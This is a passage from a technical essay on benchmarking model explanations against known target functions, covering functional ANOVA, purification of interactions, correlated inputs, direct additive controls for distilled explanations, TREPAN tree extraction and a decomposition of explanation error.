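At the point $x_1=x_2=0.5$, the product $x_1x_2$ contributes 0.25. Main effects give neither feature any of it, so 0.25 is missing from the explanation. Total effects give 0.25 to each feature, which counts it twice. An equal split gives each feature 0.125, and the sum is right. Shapley values split interactions equally in this way when the features are independent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, write the rule as

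$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \ni i} \frac{f_S(x_S)}{|S|},$$

where $f_S$ is the part of the function that belongs to the set of features $S$, and $|S|$ is the number of features in the set. A distilled additive explanation shares out interactions differently: each curve absorbs whatever the best additive approximation can express, and the rest is lost.

Averaging a total effect at each value of the feature gives a feature shape. The total effect's variance can also be measured, and it may lead to a different conclusion, as happens with F2 below.

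### Conditions that make the parts unique

Shapley's rule works only if the parts $f_S$ are already fixed. Functional ANOVA, which applies the statistical analysis of variance to a whole function, fixes them. It writes the function as a constant, a part for each feature, a part for each pair, and so on:

$$f(x) = f_0 + \sum_i f_i(x_i) + \sum_{i<j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j) + \dots$$

Giles Hooker brought the method to machine-learning models in 2004, with three properties that hold for independent features. Every part except the constant averages to zero, any two parts are uncorrelated, and the variances of the parts add up to the variance of the function. An interaction must also average to zero over either of its features while the other stays fixed, so it cannot contain anything that a single-feature curve could express. Only one set of parts meets these conditions:

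$$f_0 = \mathbb{E}[f], \qquad f_i = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i] - f_0, \qquad f_{ij} = \mathbb{E}[f \mid x_i,x_j] - f_i - f_j - f_0.$$

For a model made of trees, Lengerich and colleagues find these parts by moving effects out of the interactions, which they call purification. They start with a table of the interaction's values. They subtract each row's average from that row and add it to the curve for the row's feature, then do the same with the columns, and repeat until every row and column averages to zero. In the AND table, the row for $x_1=1$ holds 0 and 1, so its average, 0.5, moves to the curve for $x_1$. The model's predictions stay the same.

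Purification can greatly change how a model is interpreted. Lengerich and colleagues trained boosted trees on the California house prices in which Tsang's group had found an interaction between longitude and latitude. Before purification, the interaction term placed the most expensive property in the Pacific Ocean. Moving the individual effects of longitude and latitude into their own curves removed this error. In the models of COMPAS scores, the choice of input distribution for averaging changed the size of some individual effects and occasionally their sign.

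Purification can also change the conclusion of a test. In 2016, Wright, Ziegler and König used several artificial functions to test whether random forests detect interactions between genetic variants, and their results suggested that forests detect them poorly. Lengerich and colleagues later purified three of those functions.

| Function | As written: each feature, product | Purified: each feature, interaction |
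|---|---|---|
| "Interaction only" | 0, 1 | 0.5, 0.25 |
| "Redundant" | 1, −1 | 0.5, −0.25 |
| "Synergistic" | 1, 1 | 1.5, 0.25 |

The function labelled "interaction only" also has individual effects, and those of the "synergistic" function are three times as strong. The interactions are equally strong in all three functions. On this reading, the forests were better at finding interactions between features with strong individual effects. This is more favourable and more specific than the original result.

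The correct explanation also depends on the scale of the output. The product $x_1x_2$ contains an interaction, but its logarithm is $\log x_1 + \log x_2$, which is additive. A network that predicts prices and one that predicts the logarithms of the same prices can therefore have different correct explanations.

### Working through F2

Tan and colleagues built F2 by adding three interactions to F1:

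$$F_2(x) = F_1(x) + x_1x_2 + |x_3|^{2|x_4|} + \sec(x_3x_5x_6)$$

The secant is one divided by the cosine. The inputs are again independent and uniform between −1 and 1, so each new term changes a feature's shape by the term's average at each value of that feature.

For the product, that average is

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1x_2 \mid x_1] = x_1\,\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 0,$$

and likewise for $x_2$. The shapes of both features therefore stay as they were in F1, a straight line and a cubic curve.

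The second term does change the shape of $x_4$:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[|x_3|^{2|x_4|} \,\middle|\, x_4\right] = \int_0^1 t^{2|x_4|}\,dt = \frac{1}{2|x_4|+1}.$$

This is a cusp that rises to 1 at $x_4=0$ and falls to one third at either end. The shape of $x_4$ is a smooth hump in F1, and in F2 it is taller and comes to a point. The same term adds $(x_3^2-1)/(2\ln|x_3|)$, a curve that is 0 in the middle and 1 at the ends, to the shape of $x_3$.

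The secant adds a shallow U to the shapes of $x_3$, $x_5$ and $x_6$, 0.07 higher at the edges than in the middle. This rise still matters for $x_5$, because its own term in F1 falls by only 0.17 from the middle to the edges.

Functional ANOVA also gives the amount of each term that no curve can absorb.

| Term | Variance | Absorbed by single-feature curves | Left as interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
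| $x_1x_2$ | 0.111 | 0% | 100% |
| $\lvert x_3\rvert^{2\lvert x_4\rvert}$ | 0.101 | 93% | 7% |
| $\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$ | 0.002 | 45% | 55% |

The second term is almost additive, although it looks like a complicated interaction. The product does not change any curve, yet it accounts for 93 per cent of the interaction in F2. An explainer could therefore return perfect feature shapes for F2 without showing its largest interaction. That interaction can be detected from variances, because the variance of the total effect of $x_2$ is 0.25, compared with 0.14 for its main effect.

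### What three explainers did with the interactions

Tan and colleagues trained the same kind of network on F2 as on F1. Its RMSE was 0.21, compared with 0.14 on F1. They then computed three sets of curves from the F2 network: distilled additive explanations, partial dependence curves, and Shapley curves. A Shapley curve shows the average of a feature's Shapley values at each value of the feature.

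The curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ looked the same as their main effects, as the calculation predicts. The distilled curve for $x_8$, which has no interactions, was also correct. For $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, all three methods gave curves closer to the total effects than to the main effects. The Shapley curves came closest to the total effects, and partial dependence gave the smoothest curves.

The distilled explanations differed from the network's outputs by an RMSE of 0.35. Even a perfect additive imitation of F2 would have an error of about 0.345, the standard deviation of the interaction it leaves out, so the distilled curves were close to the best possible.

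Tan and colleagues conclude that each method allocates the interactions slightly differently, that all the allocations are valid, and that nobody can measure which is best. This is true of the general problem, but the experiment on F2 is weak evidence for it. With independent inputs, the three methods should return the same curves. Partial dependence and the best additive approximation both equal the single-feature part $f_i$ plus a constant. A Shapley value also includes a share of each interaction, but every interaction averages to zero at a fixed value of the feature, so averaging the Shapley values removes these shares. The differences between the curves must therefore come from estimation. Tan and colleagues mention two likely causes: trees produce jagged curves, and the Shapley curves average over fewer points.

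The allocations really do differ for a single prediction, where the interaction does not average out, and for correlated inputs.

### Correlated inputs

When $x_1$ and $x_2$ are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, partial dependence correctly gives each feature in the additive function $x_1+x_2$ a straight line of slope 1. Tan and colleagues note that partial dependence recovers the parts of any additive function, however the features are correlated.

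Averaging over only the rows that share a value of $x_1$ gives a different result, because $x_2$ averages $0.8x_1$ in those rows. The curve for $x_1$ therefore has a slope of 1.8. (Statisticians call this a marginal plot, although it uses the conditional distribution.) If the function were just $x_1$, the dummy feature $x_2$ would still get a line of slope 0.8. Such averages give the expected output when only one feature's value is known, and they recover the parts of an additive function only when the features are independent.

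When correlated features also interact, there may be no agreed answer. For the product $x_1x_2$ with the same two features, one can work out the curve for $x_1$ exactly under each definition.

| Definition of the curve | Curve for $x_1$, up to a constant |
|---|---|
| Partial dependence | flat |
| Accumulated local effects | $0.40\,x_1^2$ |
| Best additive approximation (distillation) | $0.49\,x_1^2$ |
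| Average over rows with the same $x_1$ | $0.80\,x_1^2$ |

All four curves correctly describe the same function, since no network has been trained here and there is no sampling error. They also differ in how much of the product's variance they explain. With this correlation, the best additive approximation explains 95 per cent and partial dependence explains none.

The third row of the table also follows from a version of functional ANOVA for correlated features, which Hooker published in 2007 as *Generalized Functional ANOVA Diagnostics for High-Dimensional Functions of Dependent Variables*. It chooses the parts that minimise

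$$\int \Big(f(x) - \sum_{S} g_S(x_S)\Big)^2 p(x)\,dx,$$

where $p$ is the density of the inputs. Each part must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller set of its own features. An interaction between $x_1$ and $x_2$ must therefore be uncorrelated with any curve in $x_1$, but the curves for $x_1$ and $x_2$ may be correlated with each other.

These conditions give a unique answer only if the features are not too strongly dependent. If $x_2$ always equals $x_1$, one can move any amount from one curve to the other. *Understanding black-box models with dependent inputs through a generalization of Hoeffding’s decomposition* (2023) proves uniqueness when no feature is an exact function of the others and a second, similar condition rules out degenerate dependence. Ferrere and colleagues give an explicit formula for the parts under a stricter condition, that the density stays above some positive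 number everywhere in a box.

They tested several explainers and additive models against those parts, using a function of $x_1$ and $x_2$ with a third, correlated feature that had no effect. All the curves followed the correct ones closely, and the methods attributed almost no effect to the third feature. The result is encouraging, but the test was not very demanding, because their input density allows no correlation above one third.

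*Functional Decomposition* warns that the parts of the generalised version can mix the effects of correlated features. The generalised version also requires the joint density of the inputs, which is usually unknown and hard to estimate. This second drawback mostly disappears in a designed test, where the density is known.

### Queries where there are no data

Partial dependence passes the test on additive functions of correlated features because it combines each value of one feature with every value of the others, including the combinations Apley warned about, which don't occur in the data. A known function gives correct outputs even for those combinations, but a trained network's outputs there may be wrong.

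Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, measured the effect on a linear target function with ten features, two of which had a correlation of 0.9. They trained random forests, small neural networks and linear models on 2,000 rows, then shuffled one column at a time and recorded how much each model's error grew. This is permutation importance, which creates the same unlikely combinations as partial dependence. (Their example of one is a pregnant man.)

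When the features were independent, permutation importance ranked them correctly for all three kinds of model. When two features were correlated, it still ranked all the features correctly for the linear models, which had the same form as the target function. For the forests and networks, it ranked the two correlated features above three others with the same coefficient of 1, and often above one with a coefficient of 1.2. These models were more flexible, and their outputs away from the data were unreliable.

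Hooker and Mentch show what those outputs look like in a simpler experiment. The labels were $x_1$ plus a little noise, and $x_2$ had no effect on them but had a correlation of 0.9 with $x_1$. Away from the data, the forests' predictions began to depend on $x_2$, because a tree bases its prediction on the nearest rows. The predictions of the 100 networks they trained varied much more away from the data than near it.

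This is a problem for anyone who scores a network's partial dependence against that of the target function. The target's partial dependence is known exactly, but the score includes the network's errors on inputs that would never occur in use. Hooker's generalised version avoids this by giving such inputs little weight. Distillation also avoids it if one trains the simple model only on realistic rows.

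Other remedies change the quantity they measure. Hooker and Mentch suggest retraining the model without the feature, or drawing new values for it that are plausible given the other features. Both methods avoid unrealistic inputs, but they also give correlated features less importance, because each feature carries some of the other's information. In a linear model of two features with a correlation of 0.9, the second method reduces a feature's importance to about a fifth of what ordinary shuffling gives. This reduction would count as an error in a benchmark that ranks features by their coefficients.

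### What a benchmark has to state

Before scoring anyone, a benchmark has to say whether its curves are the terms in the formula or averages over the data. Suppose a tester uses the term $e^{-2x_4^2}$ as the correct shape of $x_4$ in F2. An explainer that returned the exact average curve would then have an error of 0.18 after centring, which is large for a curve whose own standard deviation is 0.29. An explainer that missed the cusp would score better. (Some benchmarks reduce this problem by matching up the effects before they compare them.)

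The definition of the correct explanation should include the input distribution, with any correlations between inputs, and the scale of the output. For a classifier, the tester must specify whether the curves add up to a probability or to its log-odds, because a model can be additive on one scale but not the other.

Sarpong and Commey (2026) ask for similar information about the explainer in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of methods that divide a single prediction among the features. They propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use these methods, and they want the studies to report choices such as what it means for a feature to be absent and what the prediction is compared with. They argue that asking which of two attributions is correct usually makes no sense until someone has fixed these choices. Benchmark designers fix them by adopting an answer key, whether or not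 they state them.

A benchmark also needs to specify whether its standard is data truth or model truth. Oh (2026), in *How do features act in an individual prediction?*, reports the two separately for a method that divides a feature's effect on one prediction into an individual part and an interaction. Applied directly to the known functions, the method found every interaction and no false ones. On models trained on data from those functions, 86 to 91 per cent of the pairs it ranked highest were true interactions, compared with 91 to 95 per cent for specialised methods. A reader could not tell from the second result alone that the method can score perfectly.

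Oh also shows that a correct interaction value may not fully explain a function's output. OR with both inputs at 1 and AND with one input at 0 have the same Shapley interaction value. But either input alone would have been enough to make OR output 1, while the input at 0 prevents the other input from having any effect on AND. A benchmark that compares only interaction values would accept the same explanation for both.

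*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, meaning they carry nearly the same linear information, no ranking can be at once faithful to each model, stable across equally good models, and complete. Designers of a benchmark with such features have to state which of these properties they will give up, for example by accepting ties between features that can replace each other.

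## The control: an additive model trained directly on the same target

Even when the true function is known, an explanation can score badly for several reasons. Suppose a distilled curve misses the cusp at $x_7=0$ in F1. The network may not have learned the cusp, the distillation may have lost it, or the boosted trees behind the curve may be unable to represent it. To narrow down the cause, Tan and colleagues trained a control model of the same additive kind as the distilled explanation, but fitted it directly to the original labels, without using a network.

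### Two networks and a control

Tan and colleagues trained two networks on the additive function F1. The large one is the two-hidden-layer network described earlier. In their trials, networks with three or four layers fitted the training data almost perfectly but did worse on held-out data. The small network has a single layer of eight units, too few to learn F1 well.

They distilled each network into an additive model made of boosted trees and computed each network's partial dependence curves. Adding up the curves in either explanation gives a prediction, and the explanation's reconstruction error is the gap between its predictions and the target function. The table gives these errors as RMSE.

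| Compared with F1 | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Distilled additive explanation | 0.12 | 0.46 |
| Partial dependence | 0.12 | 0.46 |

The direct control had an error of 0.02, which is less than 1 per cent of the standard deviation of F1's outputs (about 2.4). The large network's error was 6 per cent of that standard deviation, and the small network's was 19 per cent.

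The models rank in the same order by how closely their curves match the formula. Tan and colleagues plotted the curves for $x_4$, where the true curve is a smooth hump, and for $x_6$, where it changes suddenly at zero. The direct control's curves match the formula almost exactly. The large network's distilled curves miss some of the complex parts, and the small network's are visibly further off. For both networks, partial dependence gave curves similar to the distilled ones.

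The large network's explanation is slightly more accurate than the network itself. This is probably because F1 has no interactions, while a network mixes all its inputs in every layer and so, as Tan and colleagues note, introduces combinations of features that F1 lacks. An additive model cannot copy those combinations, so it leaves out part of the network's error. A low reconstruction error therefore does not always mean the explanation is good, because here it comes partly from omitting something the network does.

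### Why the mismatch belongs to the network

The control's error of 0.02 shows that an additive model can closely approximate F1, and that the training procedure can find such a model with the available data. Distillation uses the same class of models and the same procedure, but trains on the network's outputs instead of the values of F1. The control is therefore what distillation would return for a network that had learned F1 perfectly. The large network's distilled explanation has six times the control's error, so the difference must come from the network's outputs. Tan and colleagues conclude that they can "safely" attribute the differences to the networks.

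This inference is sound but narrow. The network's error of 0.14 had already shown that the network differs from F1. The control also shows that the faults in the curves don't come from a general weakness of boosted trees, such as an inability to fit sharp bends. It does not show that the curves describe the network's faults correctly.

The argument also does not apply directly to partial dependence. Partial dependence fits no model, so the success of boosted trees is not evidence about it. The matching control is to compute the partial dependence of F1 itself, querying the true function as if it were the network. Heiß and colleagues use the true function's curves as their reference in this way. Partial dependence passes this control on F1 because it recovers the parts of any additive function.

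### Does the additive class fit the network?

The direct control shows that additive models can fit $f^*$, but a distilled explanation has to fit $\hat f$, which contains interactions that $f^*$ lacks. The fidelity error measures the gap between the explanation's predictions and the network's outputs. In an earlier version of the study, Tan and colleagues reported fidelity errors of 0.08 for the large network and 0.14 for the small one, so each explanation leaves out part of its network.

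The omission probably did little harm to the curves. Tan and colleagues also distilled the networks into additive models made of splines instead of trees, and got almost identical shapes. Partial dependence is further evidence because it is a different method that estimates the same curves as distillation when the inputs are independent.

A more direct check would be to add pairwise terms to the distilled model. If the fidelity error fell close to zero and the purified single-feature curves stayed the same, the original curves would be right and the missing part would consist of interactions between pairs of features. Tan and colleagues did not report this check for F1, but they did add pairwise terms when explaining networks trained on real data.

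| Dataset and measure | Network | Distilled, additive | Distilled, with pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicycle rentals (RMSE, lower is better) | 0.38 | 0.98 | 0.60 |
| Loan scores (RMSE, lower is better) | 1.91 | 2.35 | 2.13 |
| Pneumonia deaths (AUC, higher is better) | 82.18 | 82.24 | 82.23 |
| FICO credit data (AUC, higher is better) | 79.37 | 79.42 | 79.44 |

The additive explanation of the bicycle network leaves out a lot, and adding pairwise terms recovers more than half of it. For pneumonia and credit, the additive explanation predicts as well as the network, and adding pairwise terms changes almost nothing. Because all these scores measure accuracy on the real labels, they show which tasks need interactions, but not how closely each explanation matches its network.

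### Targets with interactions

A purely additive control does not work on F2 because F2 has interactions, and even the best additive approximation has a larger error (about 0.345) than the network (0.21). The control's error would therefore give no reason to attribute a mismatch to the network.

Pairwise terms solve this problem too, if both the control and the distilled model have them. They can express all of F2 except the three-way part of $\sec(x_3x_5x_6)$, which has a standard deviation of about 0.02. A well-trained control could therefore be almost as accurate on F2 as the additive control was on F1.

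An additive control is still useful on F2 for comparing curves rather than errors. Without label noise, training the control on F2 is the same as distilling F2 itself, so its curves are the ones distillation would produce for a network that had learned F2 perfectly. If the real network's distilled curves differ from these, the difference again comes from the network, apart from any fitting error.

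### Variation between runs

Tan and colleagues tried several random initialisations and five data splits when choosing the networks' settings, but they give one error per network on F1, with no measure of spread. The small network's error was 0.48 in the earlier version and 0.46 in the later one, which suggests that the overall error is fairly stable. The curves may be less stable. In simulations by Wang and colleagues, the same feature ranked first in one model and eleventh in another with nearly equal accuracy.

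The missed detail in the curve for $x_6$ could thus be typical of networks of this size or an accident of one training run. Retraining with new seeds would show which. Heiß and colleagues refit their models repeatedly and compare the average curve with the true one. A fault that remains in the average is systematic. The spread of the curves around the average shows how unreliable a single run is. Refitting the direct control as well would show how much of the spread comes from fitting the additive models.

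### Predicting where a network errs

The large network's error rose from 0.14 to 0.17 at "hard" points, where its distilled curves were wrong. For the small network, Tan and colleagues did the opposite and tested "easy" points, where its curves matched the formula. Its error there was 0.42, compared with 0.48 overall.

Both results went in the predicted direction, but the differences are modest, and Tan and colleagues report neither the number of points nor any uncertainty. They also tested each network on only one kind of point. Most of the "hard" values are at or near a kink or bend in F1, where almost any network would be less accurate, so someone who had only the formula could have made the same prediction. A more demanding test would also require predicting whether the network's output is too high or too low, and by how much.

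*How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?* (2026) describes a check that avoids the problem of shared difficulty. The paper studies small "student" networks, distilled from larger "teachers", that classify jets (sprays of particles from high-energy collisions). In all 30 pairs, the distilled student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than the same student trained without a teacher. When two teachers disagreed about a background jet, a student was more likely to accept it if its own teacher had. The students had therefore learned their own teachers' particular mistakes. These students are networks, not readable explanations, but the same design would suit F1. One could train two large networks with different seeds and test whether each one's curves predict its own errors better than the other's.

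Another test of whether curves follow the network is to build a known difference into two networks. Tan and colleagues trained one network on pneumonia patients' original measurements and another on measurements that experts had grouped into ranges, such as normal and mildly raised. They distilled both using only the original measurements. The second network's curves for blood oxygen and breathing rate showed the experts' ranges, which the distilled model could have learned only from the network's outputs because its own inputs were ungrouped.

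### The same control on real scores

Researchers can also use a direct control when nobody knows the target function, though its results are harder to interpret. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2017) used one in *Distill-and-Compare* to audit risk scores from policing, criminal justice and lending without querying the models behind them. They trained two additive models with pairwise terms on the same records. One, the distilled explanation, predicted the risk score, and the other, the direct control, predicted the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower defaulted.

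They call it critical that both models belong to the same class, because this lets them subtract one model's curve for a feature from the other's. Where necessary, they also transformed the risk scores to put the two models' outputs on the same scale. They then computed confidence intervals for the differences between the curves, to avoid mistaking noise for disagreement.

In two of the audits, at least part of the score's true structure was known. One score was a published rule for predicting whether a person stopped by New York police had a weapon. It gave three points for a suspicious object, one for the sight or sound of criminal activity, and one for a bulge in the clothing. The distilled model, trained on 126,457 stops with 40 features, recovered the weights 3, 1 and 1 and gave every other feature a weight of zero.

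The other was a Chicago police score for the risk of being involved in a shooting. The police had released 16 features and said the score used only eight of them. The distilled model gave no importance to the unused eight, while the direct control gave them some because they helped to predict the outcomes. This is clearer evidence than the F1 experiment gave that distillation describes the model rather than the data.

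In the audit of COMPAS, the two models disagreed about women, whom COMPAS rated as higher risk than the outcomes supported. Tan and colleagues list several possible reasons for such differences. The data may contain too few people from some groups (only 19 per cent were women), the score may come from a simpler model, or it may use features missing from the records. They say they need further tests to tell which is right. F1 largely avoids these problems because the tester knows every input and can sample the whole range evenly.

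### Trees extracted from networks and trees learned from data

Researchers were comparing extracted and directly trained models long before these studies. In the 1990s, Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* introduced TREPAN, an algorithm that turns a network into a decision tree. An ordinary tree algorithm has fewer and fewer examples as it moves down the tree. TREPAN avoids this by generating artificial inputs and having the network label them, so it considers at least 1,000 examples for every split.

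As controls, Craven and Shavlik trained trees directly on the data with two standard algorithms, C4.5 and ID2-of-3. The extracted trees were more accurate than both in all four domains. For heart disease, the extracted trees were right in 81.8 per cent of cases, compared with 71.0 and 74.6 per cent for the direct trees and 84.5 per cent for the networks. On F1, by contrast, the direct control was far more accurate than the distilled explanation.

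TREPAN's splits can test whether at least *m* of *n* conditions hold, while C4.5 tests one feature at a time, so part of the difference between them could come from the kind of tree. In *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, Craven (1996) used a stricter control, ID2-of-3, which already had *m*-of-*n* splits, and gave it several of TREPAN's other refinements. The table shows the percentage of test cases each model classified correctly.

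| Task | Network | Direct tree (improved ID2-of-3) | Extracted tree (TREPAN) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1 | 91.9 | 93.1 |
| Heart disease | 84.5 | 76.2 | 83.2 |
| Stress in English words | 87.2 | 85.3 | 83.9 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6 | 82.7 | 87.4 |
| Telephone faults (several networks combined) | 65.3 | 60.4 | 63.3 |
| Votes in Congress | 92.2 | 90.8 | 91.3 |

The extracted trees were more accurate than the direct trees on five of the six tasks, and significantly more accurate than both kinds of direct tree on three of them (protein-coding DNA, heart disease and telephone faults). Craven attributes the exception, word stress, largely to a size limit. He allowed extracted trees at most 31 internal nodes, while the direct trees for that task averaged 137.

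He chose these tasks because networks outperformed trees on them, which helps to explain the reversal. When the data cover only a few hundred patients, a good network's outputs can be more useful training labels than the recorded outcomes. On F1, the labels were exact and plentiful, and the networks were worse than an additive model.

A direct control measures how well a model class performs with particular data and a particular training procedure, which may be worse than the best the class can do. For heart disease, the extracted trees show that the direct algorithm missed more accurate trees of a similar kind. A poor result from a direct control is therefore only weak evidence that the class is too limited, while a nearly perfect result, as on F1, rules out both the class and the training procedure as the problem.

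TREPAN's artificial inputs are another difference between the two kinds of tree. When Craven removed them, the extracted trees matched their networks less well on three tasks and about equally well on two. On the telephone-fault task they matched better, probably because the features depend on one another and the artificial inputs did not reflect this. The distilled models and the control for F1 used the same samples, so they do not differ in this way.

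Craven tested another possible explanation for the extracted tree's advantage in a study of exchange rates. The network used only 20 of the 69 available features, so the extracted tree might have done better because the network had already discarded the useless ones. He retrained the direct trees on the same 20 features. The accuracy of C4.5 rose from 52.8 to 54.6 per cent and that of the improved ID2-of-3 fell from 59.3 to 57.4 per cent, while the extracted tree reached 60.6 per cent. Feature selection does not seem to explain its lead, but there were only 216 test days and none of the differences was statistically significant.

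### A baseline for fidelity

Direct controls can also show whether high fidelity is meaningful. In *Interpreting Random Forests*, Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues (2026) fitted one decision tree to a random forest's predictions and an identically configured tree to the original outcomes. They repeated this 100 times in each of eleven simulated settings.

In one classification setting, the models had to recognise a digit from the seven segments of a display. Each segment had a 10 per cent chance of being wrong, and there were also 17 irrelevant inputs. Here the direct tree matched the forest's predictions better than every method designed or adapted to explain the forest. Across the three classification settings, the direct tree and the tree fitted to the forest had the best average ranks for agreement with the forest. But in the eight regression settings, the direct tree was generally among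 the methods that matched the forest least well.

A tree can thus agree with a forest simply because both have learned the same task. Mairhöfer and colleagues still prefer the tree fitted to the forest's predictions because they consider it the more direct explanation, but for classification the agreement scores alone do not support that choice. An explanation's fidelity is informative only if it exceeds that of a control trained directly on the same target.

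The distilled explanations of F1 pass this test. The control is within 0.02 of F1 and the large network is 0.14 away, so the control and the network must differ by at least 0.12. The distilled explanation differed from the network by only 0.08. For the small network, the control must differ by at least 0.44, compared with 0.14 for the distilled explanation. The distilled curves therefore contain information about each network that even a nearly perfect model of F1 lacks.

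## Dividing the error among the explainer, the network and the model class

A direct control can show that the additive class did not cause a bad explanation, but it does not show how much of the error each remaining cause contributes. With squared errors, a short calculation gives much of the answer, using only figures that a test on a known function already produces: the network's error, the explanation's error and the gap between the two.

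### Three sources of error

Suppose an explainer returns an additive explanation $\hat g$ of a network $\hat f$, which was trained on a target function $f^*$. Let $A^*$ be the best additive fit to the target function and $g$ the best additive fit to the network, where "best" means the smallest average squared difference over the inputs. Whatever these fits leave over is interaction:

$$f^* = A^* + I^*, \qquad \hat f = g + \hat I.$$

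The explanation's error is then a sum of three parts:

$$\hat g - f^* = \underbrace{(\hat g - g)}_{\text{explainer}} + \underbrace{(g - A^*)}_{\text{network}} - \underbrace{I^*}_{\text{model class}}$$

The first part is the explainer's fitting error, the second is the error in the curves the network has learned, and the third is the part of the target function that no additive model can express.

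The third part separates cleanly from the other two. $I^*$ must be uncorrelated with every additive function, because otherwise one could improve $A^*$ by adding a little of that function to it, and $A^*$ is already the best fit. Since $\hat g - A^*$ is additive, the squares simply add up:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat g - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(I^{*2}) + \mathbb{E}(\hat g - A^*)^2.$$

The explainer's part and the network's part are both additive functions, so they can be correlated, and squaring their sum leaves a cross term:

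$$\mathbb{E}(\hat g - A^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\hat g - g)^2 + \mathbb{E}(g - A^*)^2 + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(\hat g - g)(g - A^*)].$$

An explainer's mistake can bring an explanation closer to the target function when it offsets the network's error. Suppose the target function is $3x_1 + 2x_1x_2$, with independent inputs spread evenly between −1 and 1. The network has learned $2.8x_1 + 1.5x_1x_2$, and the explainer returns $2.7x_1$. The total squared error is 0.474, of which 0.444 comes from the missing interaction. The other 0.030 consists of 0.013 from the network, 0.003 from the explainer and 0.013 from the cross term, which is positive because both errors make the slope too small. If the explainer had returned $2.9x_1$ instead, it would have misdescribed the network by the same amount, but the cross term would have been negative and the 0.030 would have shrunk to 0.003.

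The network's error in the interaction, 1.5 instead of 2, has no effect on any of these numbers. It affects the fidelity error, which has its own split:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - \hat g)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\hat I^2) + \mathbb{E}(\hat g - g)^2.$$

So the fidelity error includes all of the network's interaction, even though an additive explainer cannot express any of it, while the reconstruction error includes none of the interaction.

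A direct control $c$, trained on noiseless labels, has the error

$$\mathbb{E}(c - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(I^{*2}) + \mathbb{E}(c - A^*)^2,$$

which is the limit of the model class plus the control's own fitting error. When the total is large, one has to calculate $I^*$ from the formula to tell them apart. The control also says nothing direct about $\hat g - g$. Its fitting error is a reasonable stand-in because the same procedure produced both models, but the procedure fitted them to different functions.

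### Interactions that the target function does not have

If the target function is additive, as F1 is, then $I^*$ is zero and $A^*$ is $f^*$ itself. Any interaction in the network is then an error, and the network's squared error splits in two:

$$\mathbb{E}(\hat f - f^*)^2 = \mathbb{E}(\hat f - g)^2 + \mathbb{E}(g - f^*)^2.$$

The first term is the interaction that the network added, and the second is the error in the network's curves. If the distilled explanation is close to $g$, its fidelity error estimates the first term and its reconstruction error estimates the second. The following figures are for the two networks that Tan and colleagues trained on F1.

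| | Large network | Small network |
|---|---|---|
| Network's error (RMSE) | 0.14 | 0.48 |
| Fidelity error of the distilled explanation | 0.08 | 0.14 |
| Added interaction, as a share of the network's squared error | 33% | 9% |
| Reconstruction error that the split predicts | 0.115 | 0.459 |
| Reconstruction error reported | 0.12 | 0.46 |

About a third of the large network's squared error is therefore interaction that F1 does not contain, compared with less than a tenth for the small network. The small network added about three times as much interaction in absolute terms, but its curves, built from only eight units, were so crude that they account for nearly all of its error.

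Tan and colleagues did not make this calculation, which combines network errors and fidelity errors from the 2018 version of their study with reconstruction errors from the 2023 version. Mixing versions makes no difference for the large network, whose error is 0.14 in both. For the small network, the 2023 error of 0.46 would give a predicted reconstruction error of 0.44, so the close agreement in the last column depends on using the 2018 error. The share of added interaction stays below a tenth either way.

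The large network's share is also approximate, since rounding alone could put it anywhere from 27 to 40 per cent. The 2018 version reports a fidelity error of 0.07 for an explanation made of splines, which would reduce the share to a quarter. Since fitting error can only increase the fidelity error, the lower figure may well be closer to the truth.

The split also shows that leaving out the network's interactions removed $0.08^2$ from a squared error of $0.14^2$, which made the distilled explanation slightly more accurate than the large network.

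Nearly all of the remaining error of 0.12 comes from the network. The direct control's fitting error was 0.02. If distillation fitted the network about as well, the error in the network's own curves must be between 0.10 and 0.14, whatever the sign of the cross term. The explainer's squared error would then be 0.0004, compared with a total of 0.0144.

Because F1's features are independent, a tester can also divide the error in the curves by feature. After centring, the squared error of the whole explanation is the sum of the squared errors of its ten curves, plus any squared error in the constant. If a network missed the weak term in $x_5$ completely, a list of errors by feature would clearly show a squared error of 0.0023 for $x_5$, about a sixth of the total. With correlated features, the errors of different curves can partly cancel, so their squared errors no longer add up to the total.

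### When a student is better than its teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a more general version of the split for additive targets. They wanted to explain an experiment in which GPT-4, trained on labels that the much smaller model GPT-2 had produced, outperformed GPT-2 on the true labels. Let $d$ be the average squared difference between two functions. Their theorem says that

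$$d(\text{student}, \text{target}) \le d(\text{teacher}, \text{target}) - d(\text{student}, \text{teacher}),$$

provided that the student is the function in its class closest to the teacher, that the class contains the target, and that the class is convex. A class is convex if every weighted average of two of its members is also a member. Charikar and colleagues call the last term the misfit. For a distilled explanation, it is the square of the fidelity error.

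The proof moves the student a small step towards the target. Because the class is convex, the new function still belongs to it and so cannot be closer to the teacher than the student was. The lines from the student to the teacher and to the target must therefore meet at an angle of at least 90 degrees, and the inequality follows. In the additive class, a step away from the target also stays within the class, so the angle must be exactly 90 degrees and the inequality becomes an equality.

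On F1, the additive model is the "strong" student and the large network is the "weak" teacher, although the additive model is less expressive. Charikar and colleagues similarly found that, with little data, the less expressive model could count as the strong one. In their tests on synthetic and real data, the student's gain closely matched the misfit.

The result applies only to explanations drawn from a convex class of models. If a lender requires that the curve for income never fall, the permitted additive models form a convex class, because the average of two curves that never fall also never falls. The inequality holds for this class, but the equality may not. Small decision trees and linear models with a limited number of terms do not form convex classes, and a student from one of these classes can be far worse than its teacher even when the class contains the target.

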